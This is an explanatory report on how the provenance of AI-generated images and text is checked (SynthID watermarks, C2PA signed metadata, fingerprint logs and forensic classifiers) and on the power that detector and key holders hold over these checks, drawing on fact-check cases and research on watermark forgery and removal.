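# Private Control over the Detection and Provenance of AI-Generated Media

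## How the origin of AI-made media is checked, and who does the checking

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. People who come across such a file often want to know its provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was made or changed. Close inspection is becoming less useful for this, so the companies that offer generative systems (the providers) have built technical methods for establishing provenance. They hide signals in the content, attach signed records to it, or keep records of what their systems produced. A detector is any tool that looks for such signs, or for statistical traces of AI, and reports a result.

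Each of these methods has an owner. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, runs SynthID, a marking system that OpenAI and others have adopted. Private bodies keep the lists of digital signatures that checking tools accept, and providers hold the logs of their users' requests. The owners decide who may run a check, what the result reveals, and which requests from journalists, researchers and governments to grant. Legislatures have only begun to restrict these decisions.

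### One fake photograph, from prompt to fact-check

On July 7, 2026, an account on X posted what looked like a photograph of Mitch McConnell, a US senator from Kentucky, on life support. The fact-checking site Lead Stories found no evidence that the scene was real (Payne, 2026, *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*). An online detection tool had found a SynthID watermark in the picture and tied it to OpenAI's tools. Snopes, another fact-checking site, also found the watermark, which had survived screenshotting on both Reddit and X, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

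The public record does not give every step in this file's history, but the usual stages are well known. Someone types a prompt, and the provider's system produces a picture. Before the user receives it, the provider's software adds the mark by changing the pixels very slightly. The software may also attach a signed record and store a trace of the picture on the company's servers. The user then posts the file, and strangers copy it. A screenshot makes a new file from the visible pixels, without anything that was attached to the original. PPC Land gives this weakness of attached records as the reason for putting marks into the content. By the time a journalist obtains a copy, only the pixels may be left.

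### Four ways to check

A watermark is a signal that a provider hides in the content itself and that a matching detector can find. In text, the signal lies in the pattern of word choices. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google watermarks pictures. Google trains two neural networks together. The encoder takes a finished image and returns a marked copy, and the decoder classifies any image as marked or unmarked. Training pushes the decoder to classify both originals and marked copies correctly, while keeping a measure of how different the two look to a person below a small limit. During training, the images also undergo random alterations such as compression, rotation and cropping, and the decoder must still classify them correctly, so a mark can survive a screenshot.

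Because the encoder works on finished images, it can be used with any company's generator. The mark can also carry a message, called the payload, which distinguishes customers who share one system. The variant that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. News reports could credit Google's watermark with exposing the McConnell picture while Lead Stories tied the picture to OpenAI, because Google's technology had marked an image made by another company's generator.

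A mark is good evidence that a particular company's software has processed the file, but weak evidence that the scene never happened. Google has told the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that a watermark cannot show whether AI made the whole image or only modified an existing one (*A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*). In a December 2026 case, a photo of the California congressman Ro Khanna watching a game with his father carried an AI watermark because someone had digitally altered parts of it to protect the family's privacy. A version without AI later turned up (Lead Stories, *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring*, 2026). Marks can also be forged. In *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker who extracts a valid mark can reapply it to other content and so fabricate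 its provenance.

Watermarks can also become undetectable when a file is altered. The European Broadcasting Union's guide for journalists, EBU (2026), lists heavy compression, filters and edits as threats, and EBU staff found that Google's detector missed a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image. The guide also cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector failed to identify some of Meta's own images after cropping. An attacker can have a second AI model redraw the picture to remove the mark. Fact-checkers therefore look for the oldest copy they can find. When a supposed photo of the German chancellor with Jeffrey Epstein spread in September 2026, Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Photo Of Merz And Epstein* (2026) relied on a watermark in the earliest versions. Checking a watermark is possible only if the provider adds it before the file leaves its servers and whoever holds the secret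 key and the decoder lets the journalist use them.

Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin, attached to the file. The main kind is Content Credentials, which follow the standard of an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) lists the parts of such a record as assertions (single statements, for instance that a generative model made the picture), a claim, a signature on the claim, and usually a cryptographic hash that binds the record to the media. A hash is a short number computed from the file's contents, and altering a single pixel changes it. The checking tool recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and verifies the signature against the signer's certificate. Microsoft notes that these are X.509 certificates,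 which websites also use to identify themselves.

If everything matches, the journalist knows that the holder of that certificate made these statements about exactly this file, but not whether the statements are true. Whether the tool accepts the signer depends on its trust list, the certificates whose signatures it treats as genuine. Unlike an AI watermark, signed metadata can also help show that a photograph is real, because cameras can sign too. But Gowal and colleagues remark that metadata is often lost by accident and is trivial to remove on purpose. The method works only if the toolmaker signs, the platforms along the way leave the record in place, and the checking tool accepts the signer.

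A provider can also keep a record of its own output. It stores a fingerprint of each image, a short set of numbers computed from how the image looks, so that near-identical images get near-identical numbers. To check a suspect file, the provider searches these fingerprints for a close match. A log can add the time, the prompt and the account. A match shows that the provider's system produced something very similar to the suspect image. Because the fingerprint depends only on the image's general appearance, taking a screenshot or stripping the metadata does little to prevent a match.

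Gowal and colleagues, who explored fingerprinting for SynthID, found it more prone to false positives than to misses, and the false positives increase as the database grows. If, hypothetically, two unrelated images matched by accident once in a billion comparisons, a search through ten billion stored items would turn up about ten accidental matches for every unrelated file. Ten billion is a realistic size, since SynthID had marked more images and video frames than that by October 2025. The team's remedy is to keep fingerprints only for a limited time, so older fakes can no longer be matched. The journalist can't run the check alone in any case, because the provider controls the database, the search and the answer.

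A forensic classifier infers AI origin from traces in the content, without relying on a mark placed there on purpose. Engineers train it on genuine and synthetic examples until it can score new ones, and the generator's provider doesn't need to cooperate. *Synthetic Media Policy* (Goodman, Williams and Hendrix, 2025) summarizes a Washington expert meeting where participants agreed that even the best tools only calculate a likelihood. One participant estimated that roughly half a dozen US companies and research firms were doing advanced work.

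Classifiers also perform worse on material unlike their training data. Erokhin and Komendantova report that Xception, a widely used model, scored 0.945 on familiar data and 0.772 on unfamiliar data in a standard benchmark. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random fake above a random genuine item, so 0.5 would be guessing. Classifiers can both miss fakes and flag genuine media as fake. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested several commercial classifiers, and one, Hive, classed a genuine café video as AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background.

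### Detection and tracing

Detection establishes that AI, or a given company's AI, made or changed a file, while tracing links the file to the account or person that generated it. Lead Stories could report that OpenAI's tools had made the McConnell picture, but if anyone could identify who typed the prompt, it was OpenAI.

Turning a system that identifies AI-made media into one that traces users can take little technical change. Cao and colleagues define the message inside a watermark as whatever the operator wants to convey, and their examples include a model ID, a timestamp and a user ID. A provider can trace users by writing a user number into the watermark, or by storing fingerprints alongside account logs, which requires no further change to the picture. A public detector that reports only "made with this company's AI" may be reading a mark that also identifies the customer, and nobody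 without the key can tell.

### What "no mark found" means

A positive result from a well-run watermark detector is strong evidence, but a negative result is compatible with almost any origin. The picture may come from a camera, from a generator that adds no mark, or from one whose marks the detector does not read. It may also have been made before its generator began adding marks, as the EBU points out for OpenAI's older models, or compression may have removed the mark. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google's portal reads SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao. Meta uses its own mark, so interoperability, the ability of one tool to read several providers' marks, is partial.

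Openly downloadable models show why better detectors will not close this gap. When a provider runs the generator on its own servers, its encoder marks every picture. People who download a model and run it themselves control the code that adds the mark, and they can delete that code. Some researchers build the mark into generation itself, which makes removal harder, but the owner of a downloaded copy can still retrain the model or pass its output through another one. When people run a model themselves, no company handles the output, so none can guarantee a mark, sign a record or keep a log, which leaves only forensic classifiers to check the file's origin.

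A negative result from a watermark detector can be weak evidence that a picture is real, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that half of 1,000 suspicious pictures are AI-made, that 60% of the AI pictures come from generators whose marks the detector reads, that 90% of those marks survive, and that the detector never reports a mark by mistake. It finds 270 of the 500 fakes. The other 730 pictures come back with no mark, and 230 of them, about 32%, are AI-made. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is fake from 50% to 32%, which is useful but far from proof that it is real. Now suppose that the forgers know about watermarks and only 10% of the fakes come from marked generators. The detector finds 45, and 455 of the 955 pictures without a mark, or 48%, are fake. Newsrooms have the most reason to fear such careful forgers, and against them a negative result provides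 almost no information.

People also mistake real images for fakes. When McConnell's office later released a real photograph, people online doubted that one too. As explained above, the absence of a watermark could not have shown that it was real. PolitiFact instead consulted a forensics expert, who judged that the version on the senator's website was a simple crop of a larger image. Readers may still assume that an image without a watermark or warning is real. Goodman and colleagues describe an "implied truth effect" in research on fact-checking labels, in which people start to believe that items without a warning are accurate once other items carry one.

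### Five decisions a company makes

All four methods leave choices to the company that runs them, which can choose as it likes unless a law or contract dictates the choice.

A company first decides whether to mark its AI-generated content. Google marks all its AI-generated imagery, but Gowal and colleagues list among their design's advantages that the mark is easy to "simply turn on or off", and they note that a company can leave awkward content, such as nearly uniform images, unmarked. In August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from AI content, though the invisible one stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). When a user does this, viewers depend on a detector to find the mark. Laws that require marking, discussed later, target the company's decision whether to mark.

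The company that owns a detector decides who may use it. Google restricted its dedicated SynthID portal to selected testers for more than a year and opened it to everyone on October 7, 2026. NVIDIA sells its video classifier to broadcasters and news agencies and gives the public a demonstration version. Attackers can practice evading a detector that is open to everyone, so companies have a security reason as well as a commercial one to restrict access. These decisions have produced a record of access granted and refused, and have led to proposals for independent services.

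A detector's operator also decides what result the user sees. The same internal score can be shown as a yes or no, a probability, a company's name, or a refusal to answer. The wording matters too, because "made or edited" with AI covers both an invented scene and a retouched snapshot. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) found that Google's tool had given that result for five images shared by politicians, though the people who posted them said they were not made or edited with AI. Google then updated the detector. Many people run the check through a chatbot, which adds errors of its own. The Intercept (2026) repeatedly asked Google's Gemini about one White House image and got contradictory answers. The operator's power consists of this control over the answer, as does the power of those who keep the trust lists for signed metadata.

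The company next decides whether to trace pictures to users. It chooses whether the payload holds a user number, whether logs tie pictures to accounts, and how long to keep either. Companies usually make these decisions before any particular dispute arises, and the decisions determine what they could disclose if a court or police force asked. These choices also matter for the later discussion of tracing and of transparency reports, in which companies periodically publish figures on government requests.

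Last, the company decides whom to answer. A journalist with a suspicious file, a researcher who wants bulk access, a person whose face appears in a fake and a ministry that wants a name are all asking for something only the company has. NewsGuard wrote to Hive twice about the café video and got no reply, and Hive was free not to give one. A government is harder to ignore, even without a court order. In American law, informal official pressure on a company to act on someone's speech is called jawboning, and the court rulings on it bear on this decision more than on any of the others.

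## What the operator of a watermark detector controls

A company that runs a watermark detector holds a secret key, which gives it most of its other powers. Google, for example, has published SynthID-Text, its method for watermarking text, but keeps the keys for its own products private. Image watermarks also depend on a secret key. Cao and colleagues describe systems in which the algorithm may be public as long as only the trusted parties that embed and verify marks know the key.

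### How SynthID-Text marks a text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), changes how the token is drawn but not the probabilities.

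The software computes a number, called the seed, from the last four tokens and the secret key. The seed determines a score of 0 or 1, called a g-value, for every token that might come next. Anyone with the key can recompute these scores, but they look like coin tosses to everyone else. Because the seed depends on the preceding tokens, the same token may score 1 in one sentence and 0 in the next.

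A knockout tournament then picks the word. Suppose the model has written "The soup was" and gives "hot", "warm" and "good" about equal probability. For a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, so some words appear several times, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher g-value advances, with ties broken at random. The four winners meet in a second round under a fresh set of g-values, and the two remaining candidates meet in a third, whose winner becomes the next word. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Running that tournament candidate by candidate would require more than a billion candidates for every word, so the software can instead calculate the result from the whole list of probabilities.

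Each match has two contestants, to preserve quality. Both are drawn from the model's own probabilities, and the g-values favor no word in advance, so averaged over all possible seeds, each word comes up exactly as often as it would without the watermark. Matches with more contestants leave a stronger watermark, but they change how often the model picks each word, which lowers quality somewhat. The software also skips the watermark when the same four tokens recur within a response, because repeating the same bias can make the text repeat itself.

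Google uses the two-contestant version in its Gemini chatbot, where it first compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within the range expected from chance.

Detection doesn't require the model. The detector splits the text into tokens, recomputes the seed and the g-values at each position, and takes the average:

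score = sum of all g-values ÷ (number of rounds × number of tokens)

In a text unrelated to the key, about half of the g-values are 1, so the score is close to 0.5. In a marked text, the winning words have more 1s, so the score is higher. The detector reports a mark if the score exceeds a threshold.

The more choice the model has, the more the score rises. In the first round, if the two contestants are different words, the winner has a g-value of 1 with a probability of 75%, because at least one contestant has a 1 in three cases out of four. If both contestants are the same word, the probability stays at 50%. When two words are equally likely and no others are possible, the contestants differ half the time, so the probability is 62.5%. When one word is nearly certain, the watermark almost disappears. Android Authority reports an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models,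 in which only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia" in a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work. Each round adds less to the score than the one before, because each uses up some of the available choice.

Longer texts are easier to classify because an average over many tokens varies less by chance. Short answers are therefore hard to detect, and so are factual statements and computer code. Dathathri and colleagues add that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models, which leaves less room for a watermark.

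### What the key holder decides

Without the key, an outsider who knows the published method still can't run the check or find out whether someone else ran it correctly. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) advises developers who watermark their own models' output to use a key of 20 to 30 random numbers, and warns that others may be able to replicate the watermark if the key isn't kept private. Each configuration also needs a detector trained to recognize it, preferably on at least 10,000 examples. Two companies can therefore use the same method and still be unable to detect each other's watermarks.

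The key holder also sets the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text as watermarked. Raising it reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more marked texts. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to accuse someone wrongly, which the score doesn't measure.

The operator then turns the score into a verdict. Google's released text detector uses two thresholds and returns "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain", according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). Dathathri and colleagues found that abstaining on some texts in this way keeps error rates low on the rest, but leaves some people without an answer.

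For images, video and audio, the portal announced in Google's *SynthID Detector* can highlight the parts of a file more likely to carry a mark. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says that Gemini, Search and Chrome instead report whether they find one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a positive result as a sign that Claude "may have" processed the content, since people also use Claude to proofread or translate their own writing. A teacher who sees only the word "watermarked" could easily take the same evidence as proof of cheating.

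Outsiders also depend on the operator to learn which output carries a mark. In the Google developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a respondent answered a question about text that other companies' software obtains from Gemini, then checked "further with the team" and corrected the answer to say that this text does carry the watermark. Nobody outside Google could have caught the mistake by examining the text. Anthropic publishes a list of the Claude models that mark their text and warns that the output of six older ones may not reliably carry the mark if the user changes certain randomness settings.

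Less information is available about the watermark's settings. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider has good reason to switch the watermark off where the model has few plausible next tokens, as in code. No provider discloses whether it does this, at what point, or for what share of its output.

### Measuring the method from outside

Google's live test measured user satisfaction with one company's product, and only Google could run it. Nemecek and colleagues, at Case Western Reserve University, wanted a comparison that anyone could repeat. They published it in September 2026, a few weeks after some users cancelled their subscriptions because Anthropic had adopted a watermark based on SynthID-Text. They couldn't test Claude or Gemini because neither provider has released matched outputs with and without the watermark, so they ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text, in its two-contestant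 form, on two publicly downloadable models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. The first answer was watermarked. The second was unmarked but started from the same random seed. The third, also unmarked, started from a different seed to show how much two ordinary answers differ. The team did the same with 364 programming problems, at ten attempts per problem. Before the runs, it set the differences it would treat as negligible. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, could change by up to 5%. Another model, comparing pairs of answers without knowing which was marked, had to choose the marked one between 45% and 55% of the time. For code, the share of programs that passed their tests could change by up to five percentage points.

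On prose, both models stayed well within these limits. Perplexity fell by 0.3% with the watermark on each model, while changing the seed alone moved it by 1.5% on Llama. The judge preferred the watermarked answers 50.1% of the time on one model and 51.5% on the other.

The results on code were slightly less reassuring. Gemma's programs passed 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama's passed 60.7% with it and 63.8% without it, a loss of 3.1 points that is unlikely to be due to chance. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, the true loss could be slightly above the five-point limit.

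The watermark was hard to detect, especially in code. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked outputs, the detector found 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens, and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens, depending on the model. The researchers compared prose with code using the ranking score from the Xception benchmark, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The detector scored 0.78 and 0.82 on prose from the two models, but only 0.55 and 0.57 on code. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Code samples were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens.

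These numbers don't measure Google's or Anthropic's own detectors, which could do better or worse. The experiment used the plain average, and Dathathri and colleagues found that some other ways of scoring the same g-values detect more. But commercial models are larger and their word choices are probably more predictable, which weakens the signal. Only the operators can measure the net effect. The results do suggest that the users who worried that the method would spoil prose had little reason to, and that the method is likely to fail at recognizing AI-written code.

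### How often a flag is right

How far a teacher or an editor should trust a flag depends on the detector's detection rate, its false-positive rate and how common marked texts are among those it checks. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 texts of about 400 tokens, finds 57% of the marked ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 200 of the texts are marked, it flags 114 of them and 8 of the 800 unmarked ones, so about 93% of its 122 flags are right.

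If only 20 texts are marked, the same detector flags about 11 of them and about 10 of the 980 others, and only about 54% of the flags are right. In general, with p as the share of marked texts, d as the detection rate and f as the false-positive rate:

share of flags that are right = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Even a better detector can be wrong about most of the texts it flags if marked texts are rare enough. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, work through an example of a million documents, of which 0.1% carry a mark. A detector that finds 90% of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce about 900 correct flags and 999 false ones, so only 47.4% of its flags would be correct.

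An operator can improve these odds with a stricter threshold. Suppose it reduced the false positive rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 30% in the case with 20 marked texts. The detector would flag about 6 marked texts and 1 unmarked one. About 86% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 14 marked texts. A newsroom looking for leads might prefer the looser threshold, while a student facing expulsion would want the stricter one. Phan and colleagues note that an internal alert, a content label, an enforcement action and a legal attribution require different standards of evidence. An operator that returns only a verdict sets one standard for all of these uses.

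The false-positive rate also needs checking. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, ran several detectors on a million unmarked texts each, with thresholds meant to produce 10 false alarms per million. Two produced 6 and 10, but a third produced 136. Testing each text against many keys raises the rate further, because each key adds another chance of an accidental match. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, find such false detections when the same watermark is used both to detect AI text and to identify its user.

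### Which claims outsiders can test

No provider of a deployed text watermark has published how it calibrated its detector or its error rates on the texts people actually submit. To show which disputes this leaves open, Nemecek and colleagues sorted users' and providers' claims about text watermarks by what would settle each one.

Anyone can test some of the operator's claims with public tools. Anthropic has stated that its watermark adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens, the units by which it bills customers. A user can inspect the output character by character and read the token count, and the results so far match Anthropic's statement. Researchers can also test claims about the method in general by running SynthID-Text on downloadable models. They have found that it reduces the quality of prose only slightly, survives light editing, and weakens greatly when someone rewrites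 or translates the text.

Testing the same claims on Claude or Gemini in particular requires the provider's cooperation. The company would have to release pairs of outputs made with and without the watermark to settle whether it harms quality in the real product. It would also have to offer a detector that reports its score to settle how well the watermark survives editing. Outsiders could use the same detector to measure how often the system flags text that a person wrote and the model only polished. Nemecek and colleagues argue that this evidence would take little to supply, since the paired outputs require only a configuration setting and the detectors already compute a score, and they conclude that providers withhold it by choice. Google's test on 20 million responses supports them on how little is required, but Google reported only totals, which no outsider could check.

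Users suspect that the watermark identifies them, and Anthropic states that it doesn't. The published method carries no identifying information, but a provider could give each customer a separate key and recognize the customer by which key matched. Outsiders couldn't rule this out even if the provider released all of its outputs. Someone independent would have to inspect how the provider creates, assigns and stores its keys, and no body currently has the accreditation or the access to do so. Researchers also lack an agreed test protocol, so the same detector could pass one benchmark and fail another.

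A person who believes a detector has wrongly attributed a text to a model can challenge the finding only through the company that runs the detector. Anthropic's text detector was still only planned when Nemecek and colleagues wrote their paper. It has since opened in a private preview for eligible organizations, and Anthropic still decides how the detector reports findings.

### Does secrecy protect the watermark?

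Companies restrict access to their watermark detectors partly so that attackers can't use them to test ways of evading detection. Access could also help a forger make a defamatory passage appear to come from a particular company's model. Researchers long assumed these dangers were real without measuring how much access to a detector adds to what attackers can already do.

In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (October 2026), Milis, Sander and colleagues compared attackers who had no detector, attackers who got a yes/no verdict, and attackers who saw a score for every token. The texts were an open model's answers to about 1,000 questions, and the false-positive rate was 0.1%. The researchers work at Meta and the University of Maryland, and Meta has an interest in the result because it developed TextSeal, the text watermark used in most of the tests.

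The success of forgery depended heavily on the attacker's access to the detector. Forgery almost never worked without access, and succeeded in about 1% of attempts or fewer when the detector gave a yes/no verdict. With full scores, success varied with the watermark and the type of attack but reached 79% in the worst case. Reporting a single probability for the whole text was nearly as risky as reporting every token's score, because an attacker can work out much of that detail by comparing answers.

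Attackers who reworked the whole text removed the watermark in most cases without access to a detector. Seeing the detector's yes/no verdict raised their success rate by roughly 4 to 11 percentage points and let them change the text a little less. Seeing its full scores made removal almost certain.

The case for secrecy is therefore strong for scores and weaker for verdicts. An operator can also limit each user's queries, which slows down anyone trying to learn from many yes/no answers. Keeping the detector secret doesn't fully prevent forgery either, since attackers can forge some watermarks by studying many marked texts. In tests by Milis and colleagues, this worked well against one configuration and almost never against the one used in their main experiments.

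These findings complicate the demand for detectors that report a score. Outside researchers need scores to check how well a deployed watermark survives editing, but public scores would make forgery practical. A company could give the public only a verdict and share scores with vetted researchers. The company itself would most likely do the vetting.

Open detection also carries a privacy risk, even for people who use AI legitimately. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* that anyone able to scan a person's public posts could learn which subjects that person relies on AI for, and use that for targeted phishing or to damage their reputation. An employer's compliance team with an unrestricted key for checking published reports could also use it to check confidential drafts.

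Huang and colleagues propose detection keys that work only on permitted kinds of content. The provider's software assigns each output a label, such as its subject, and binds the watermark to that label. A conference organizer could give each area chair a key for papers in that chair's field, and all other papers would appear unmarked when checked with it. The scheme needs software that assigns the same label to a text even after someone has edited it. It also can't stop a chair from misusing the key within the permitted field, and the provider still sets the rules for who gets which key.

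### Opening part of the key

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise between a closed detector and a fully open one. The provider uses two keys, and for each token the software picks one at random with equal probability. The provider publishes one key in a public detector and keeps the other private. The provider's own detector combines the evidence from both keys.

The private key also helps to expose tampering. In text that nobody has tampered with, watermarked or not, the public and private keys should give about the same score. Someone who uses the public detector to tamper with text changes mainly the public score, which creates a gap between the two. To judge whether a gap is suspicious, the provider's software takes the difference between the two scores at every token, flips the signs of these differences at random, adds them up, and repeats this 50,000 times. If very few of the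 random totals are as extreme as the real one, the software reports tampering.

In the tests, the strongest forgeries fooled the public detector on almost every text, but the private check caught most of them. Forgers who knew about the check and adapted to it got up to about 45% of their attempts past both stages. These results assume that the public detector reveals full scores. When the public half gave only a yes/no verdict, attackers who tried to remove the mark did about as well as those with no detector. Milis and colleagues applied the same construction to a SynthID-Text watermark and found similar protection against attackers who relied on the public detector.

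The public half carries only part of the signal, so an outsider needs a longer text than the provider does to reach the same confidence. Running two tests also roughly doubles the false-positive rate, from 0.1% to 0.2%, because either test can wrongly flag an unmarked text. Successful forgeries are a more serious problem for the people who receive them, because the public tool will report a mark and only the provider, or a partner with access, can find the signs of tampering. The public would no longer need the provider for routine checks but would still need it in disputed cases.

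### Detectors that don't require trust in the operator

With a public-key watermark, the provider uses a private key to embed a digital signature in the text, and anyone can verify that signature with a public key, without going through the operator. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, so making the detector public doesn't help anyone forge the watermark.

A signature is hard to fit into ordinary prose. Luan and colleagues tested one such scheme on a small open model and found that it needed about 1,000 tokens. At that length it detected 97.4% of marked texts, but the writing became much worse. Perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, rose from about 5 to 1,885, and the model's success rate on a standard set of programming problems fell from about 55% to zero. Replacing some words with synonyms destroyed the signature.

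The test covered a single implementation, and a later one may do better. But according to Milis and colleagues, no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at the same time.

VOW, a system built by Luan and colleagues, lets the user check the provider's work while the provider keeps the key. They designed it for an organization that wants to know whether its confidential documents contain AI-written text. With an ordinary detector, the organization must upload the documents to the provider and trust the answer. VOW uses an older kind of watermark than SynthID-Text. At each position, the key divides the possible next words into "green" and "red", the model is more likely to choose green words, and the detector counts the green words in the text.

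Before it marks anything, the provider publishes a signed record that fixes its public key, the statistical test and the threshold. To check a document, the organization's software converts each word and the two before it into a value, h. It raises h to a random secret power r and sends the provider only the result, h^r, so the provider never sees the text. The provider raises h^r to the power of its secret key k and returns h^(rk), with a proof that it used the key that matches its public key. The organization then removes r to get h^k, which determines whether the word is green, but it never learns k.

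The organization then counts the green words and applies the published test itself. The provider can refuse to take part, but it can't return a false result without the proof failing, and it can't secretly change the threshold for an inconvenient document. The organization can save a record of the exchange and later show it, with the document, to a court or an auditor, who can recheck the result without the provider's help.

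With a threshold meant to allow one false alarm in 100,000 texts, VOW detected 99.4% of watermarked 200-token passages, far more than the 39% that Nemecek and colleagues found with a looser threshold. This is partly because VOW's watermark shifts the model's choice of words. With the watermark, perplexity rose from 5.10 to 6.71, the success rate on the programming problems fell from about 55% to 50%, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 81% to 78%. The exchange also requires about 13.5 times as much data as the text itself, which is a small amount for a report but a large one for an archive.

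VOW's privacy makes it easier to abuse. The user learns the exact color of every word, which amounts to the full scores that Milis and colleagues found dangerous. Luan and colleagues showed that someone without the key can use this feedback to produce text that passes the check, and all 1,000 texts produced this way in their test passed. A provider might notice this if it could read the queries, but VOW hides them. Rewriting a text defeats VOW, as it does the other text watermarks the team tested, so VOW suits documents that nobody has tried to disguise.

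The proof also covers only the check, so a provider can declare that it marks all its output and then leave some unmarked, and the check on an unmarked document will still be valid. To discover this, someone would have to collect samples of the provider's output and test them for the promised mark.

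## Signed metadata and the bodies that decide which signatures count

Checking a watermark requires the key holder's cooperation, but anyone can check signed metadata, because the attached certificate contains the public key needed for the check. The company that signed a file therefore can't stop a journalist from checking it. Control lies with the body that decides whose signatures a checking tool should accept, and with the platforms, which can delete the metadata before anyone sees the file.

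### Making and checking a record

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, uses a photograph as its example. When the user presses the shutter, the camera writes assertions, which include details of the camera, a thumbnail and a hash that binds the record to the picture. C2PA (2025) defines 20 standard assertions and requires at least two in every record. One describes the actions the signer says took place, such as "created" or "edited", and the other holds the hash. The camera then writes a claim, which lists the assertions and names the tool that produced the record, and signs it with the camera's private key.

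A forger who alters the picture can replace the hash to match, but then the assertion no longer matches the claim. If the forger also rewrites the claim, the signature fails, and only the holder of the private key can produce a new one that matches.

Most published photographs pass through other software first. If an editing program supports the standard, it checks the existing record, stores it as an "ingredient" of the new version along with the result of that check, and signs its own record. A generator can also list the user's prompt as an ingredient. If one program in the sequence writes nothing, the history has a gap. C2PA accepts such gaps and holds that people can still rely on whoever signed last.

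After verifying the hash and the signature, the tool must establish whose key made the signature. The certificate is signed by a certification authority, a company that vouches for who owns a key. Another authority may have signed that authority's own certificate. The tool follows this chain upward until it reaches a certificate on its trust list.

Certificates expire, so a record could become invalid just because it is old. To prevent this, a time-stamping authority can sign a statement that the record existed at a certain moment, and the tool then checks whether the certificate was valid at that moment. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for these authorities.

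The specification distinguishes a valid record from a trusted one by whether the signer's certificate chain ends on the trust list. Anyone with modest technical skill can generate a key, issue themselves a certificate in the name of a famous news agency, and sign a fake photograph. The hash will match and the signature will verify, so the tool can detect a problem with the signer only by checking the chain against the list.

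### What a valid signature proves

The signer is normally a product, such as a camera model or a piece of software, not a person. *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025), a presentation by two people who work on the standard, describes a second, optional signature for people and organizations that want to put their own names to their work. The Creator Assertions Working Group, a separate body, writes the rules for this signature.

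C2PA acknowledges that a valid signature doesn't make a record's contents true. According to Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), notes on a talk by Scott Perry, C2PA takes responsibility for a record's statements about what a product does, such as a camera taking a picture, but not for a photographer's own statement that they took it.

A person could use a signing camera to photograph a screen showing an AI-generated riot. The camera would correctly record that it had taken a photograph, and the image would pass every check, even though the riot never happened. Participants in the expert meeting that Goodman and colleagues summarized warned that marking media as authentic may imply that it is trustworthy, when a cleverly cropped but otherwise unaltered photograph can be just as misleading.

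Signed metadata can also contradict a watermark in the same file. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced files with a valid C2PA record asserting human authorship and an AI watermark in the pixels. Both checks succeed because neither uses the other's result. A newsroom that reads only the signed record would see a valid signature on a false claim of human authorship.

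C2PA's *FAQs* state that faking a record is infeasible because it would require breaking current cryptographic standards. That is a fair description of forging a signature without the key, but an attacker can instead get a legitimate product to sign something false. Perry and Scouten's own list of threats includes stolen keys, misuse of the signing tool, and tampering with a file before the tool signs it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the specifications and includes a mathematical analysis of the core protocols. It concludes that C2PA doesn't meet its claimed security goals and is too unreliable for high-stakes uses.

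### Who keeps the trust list

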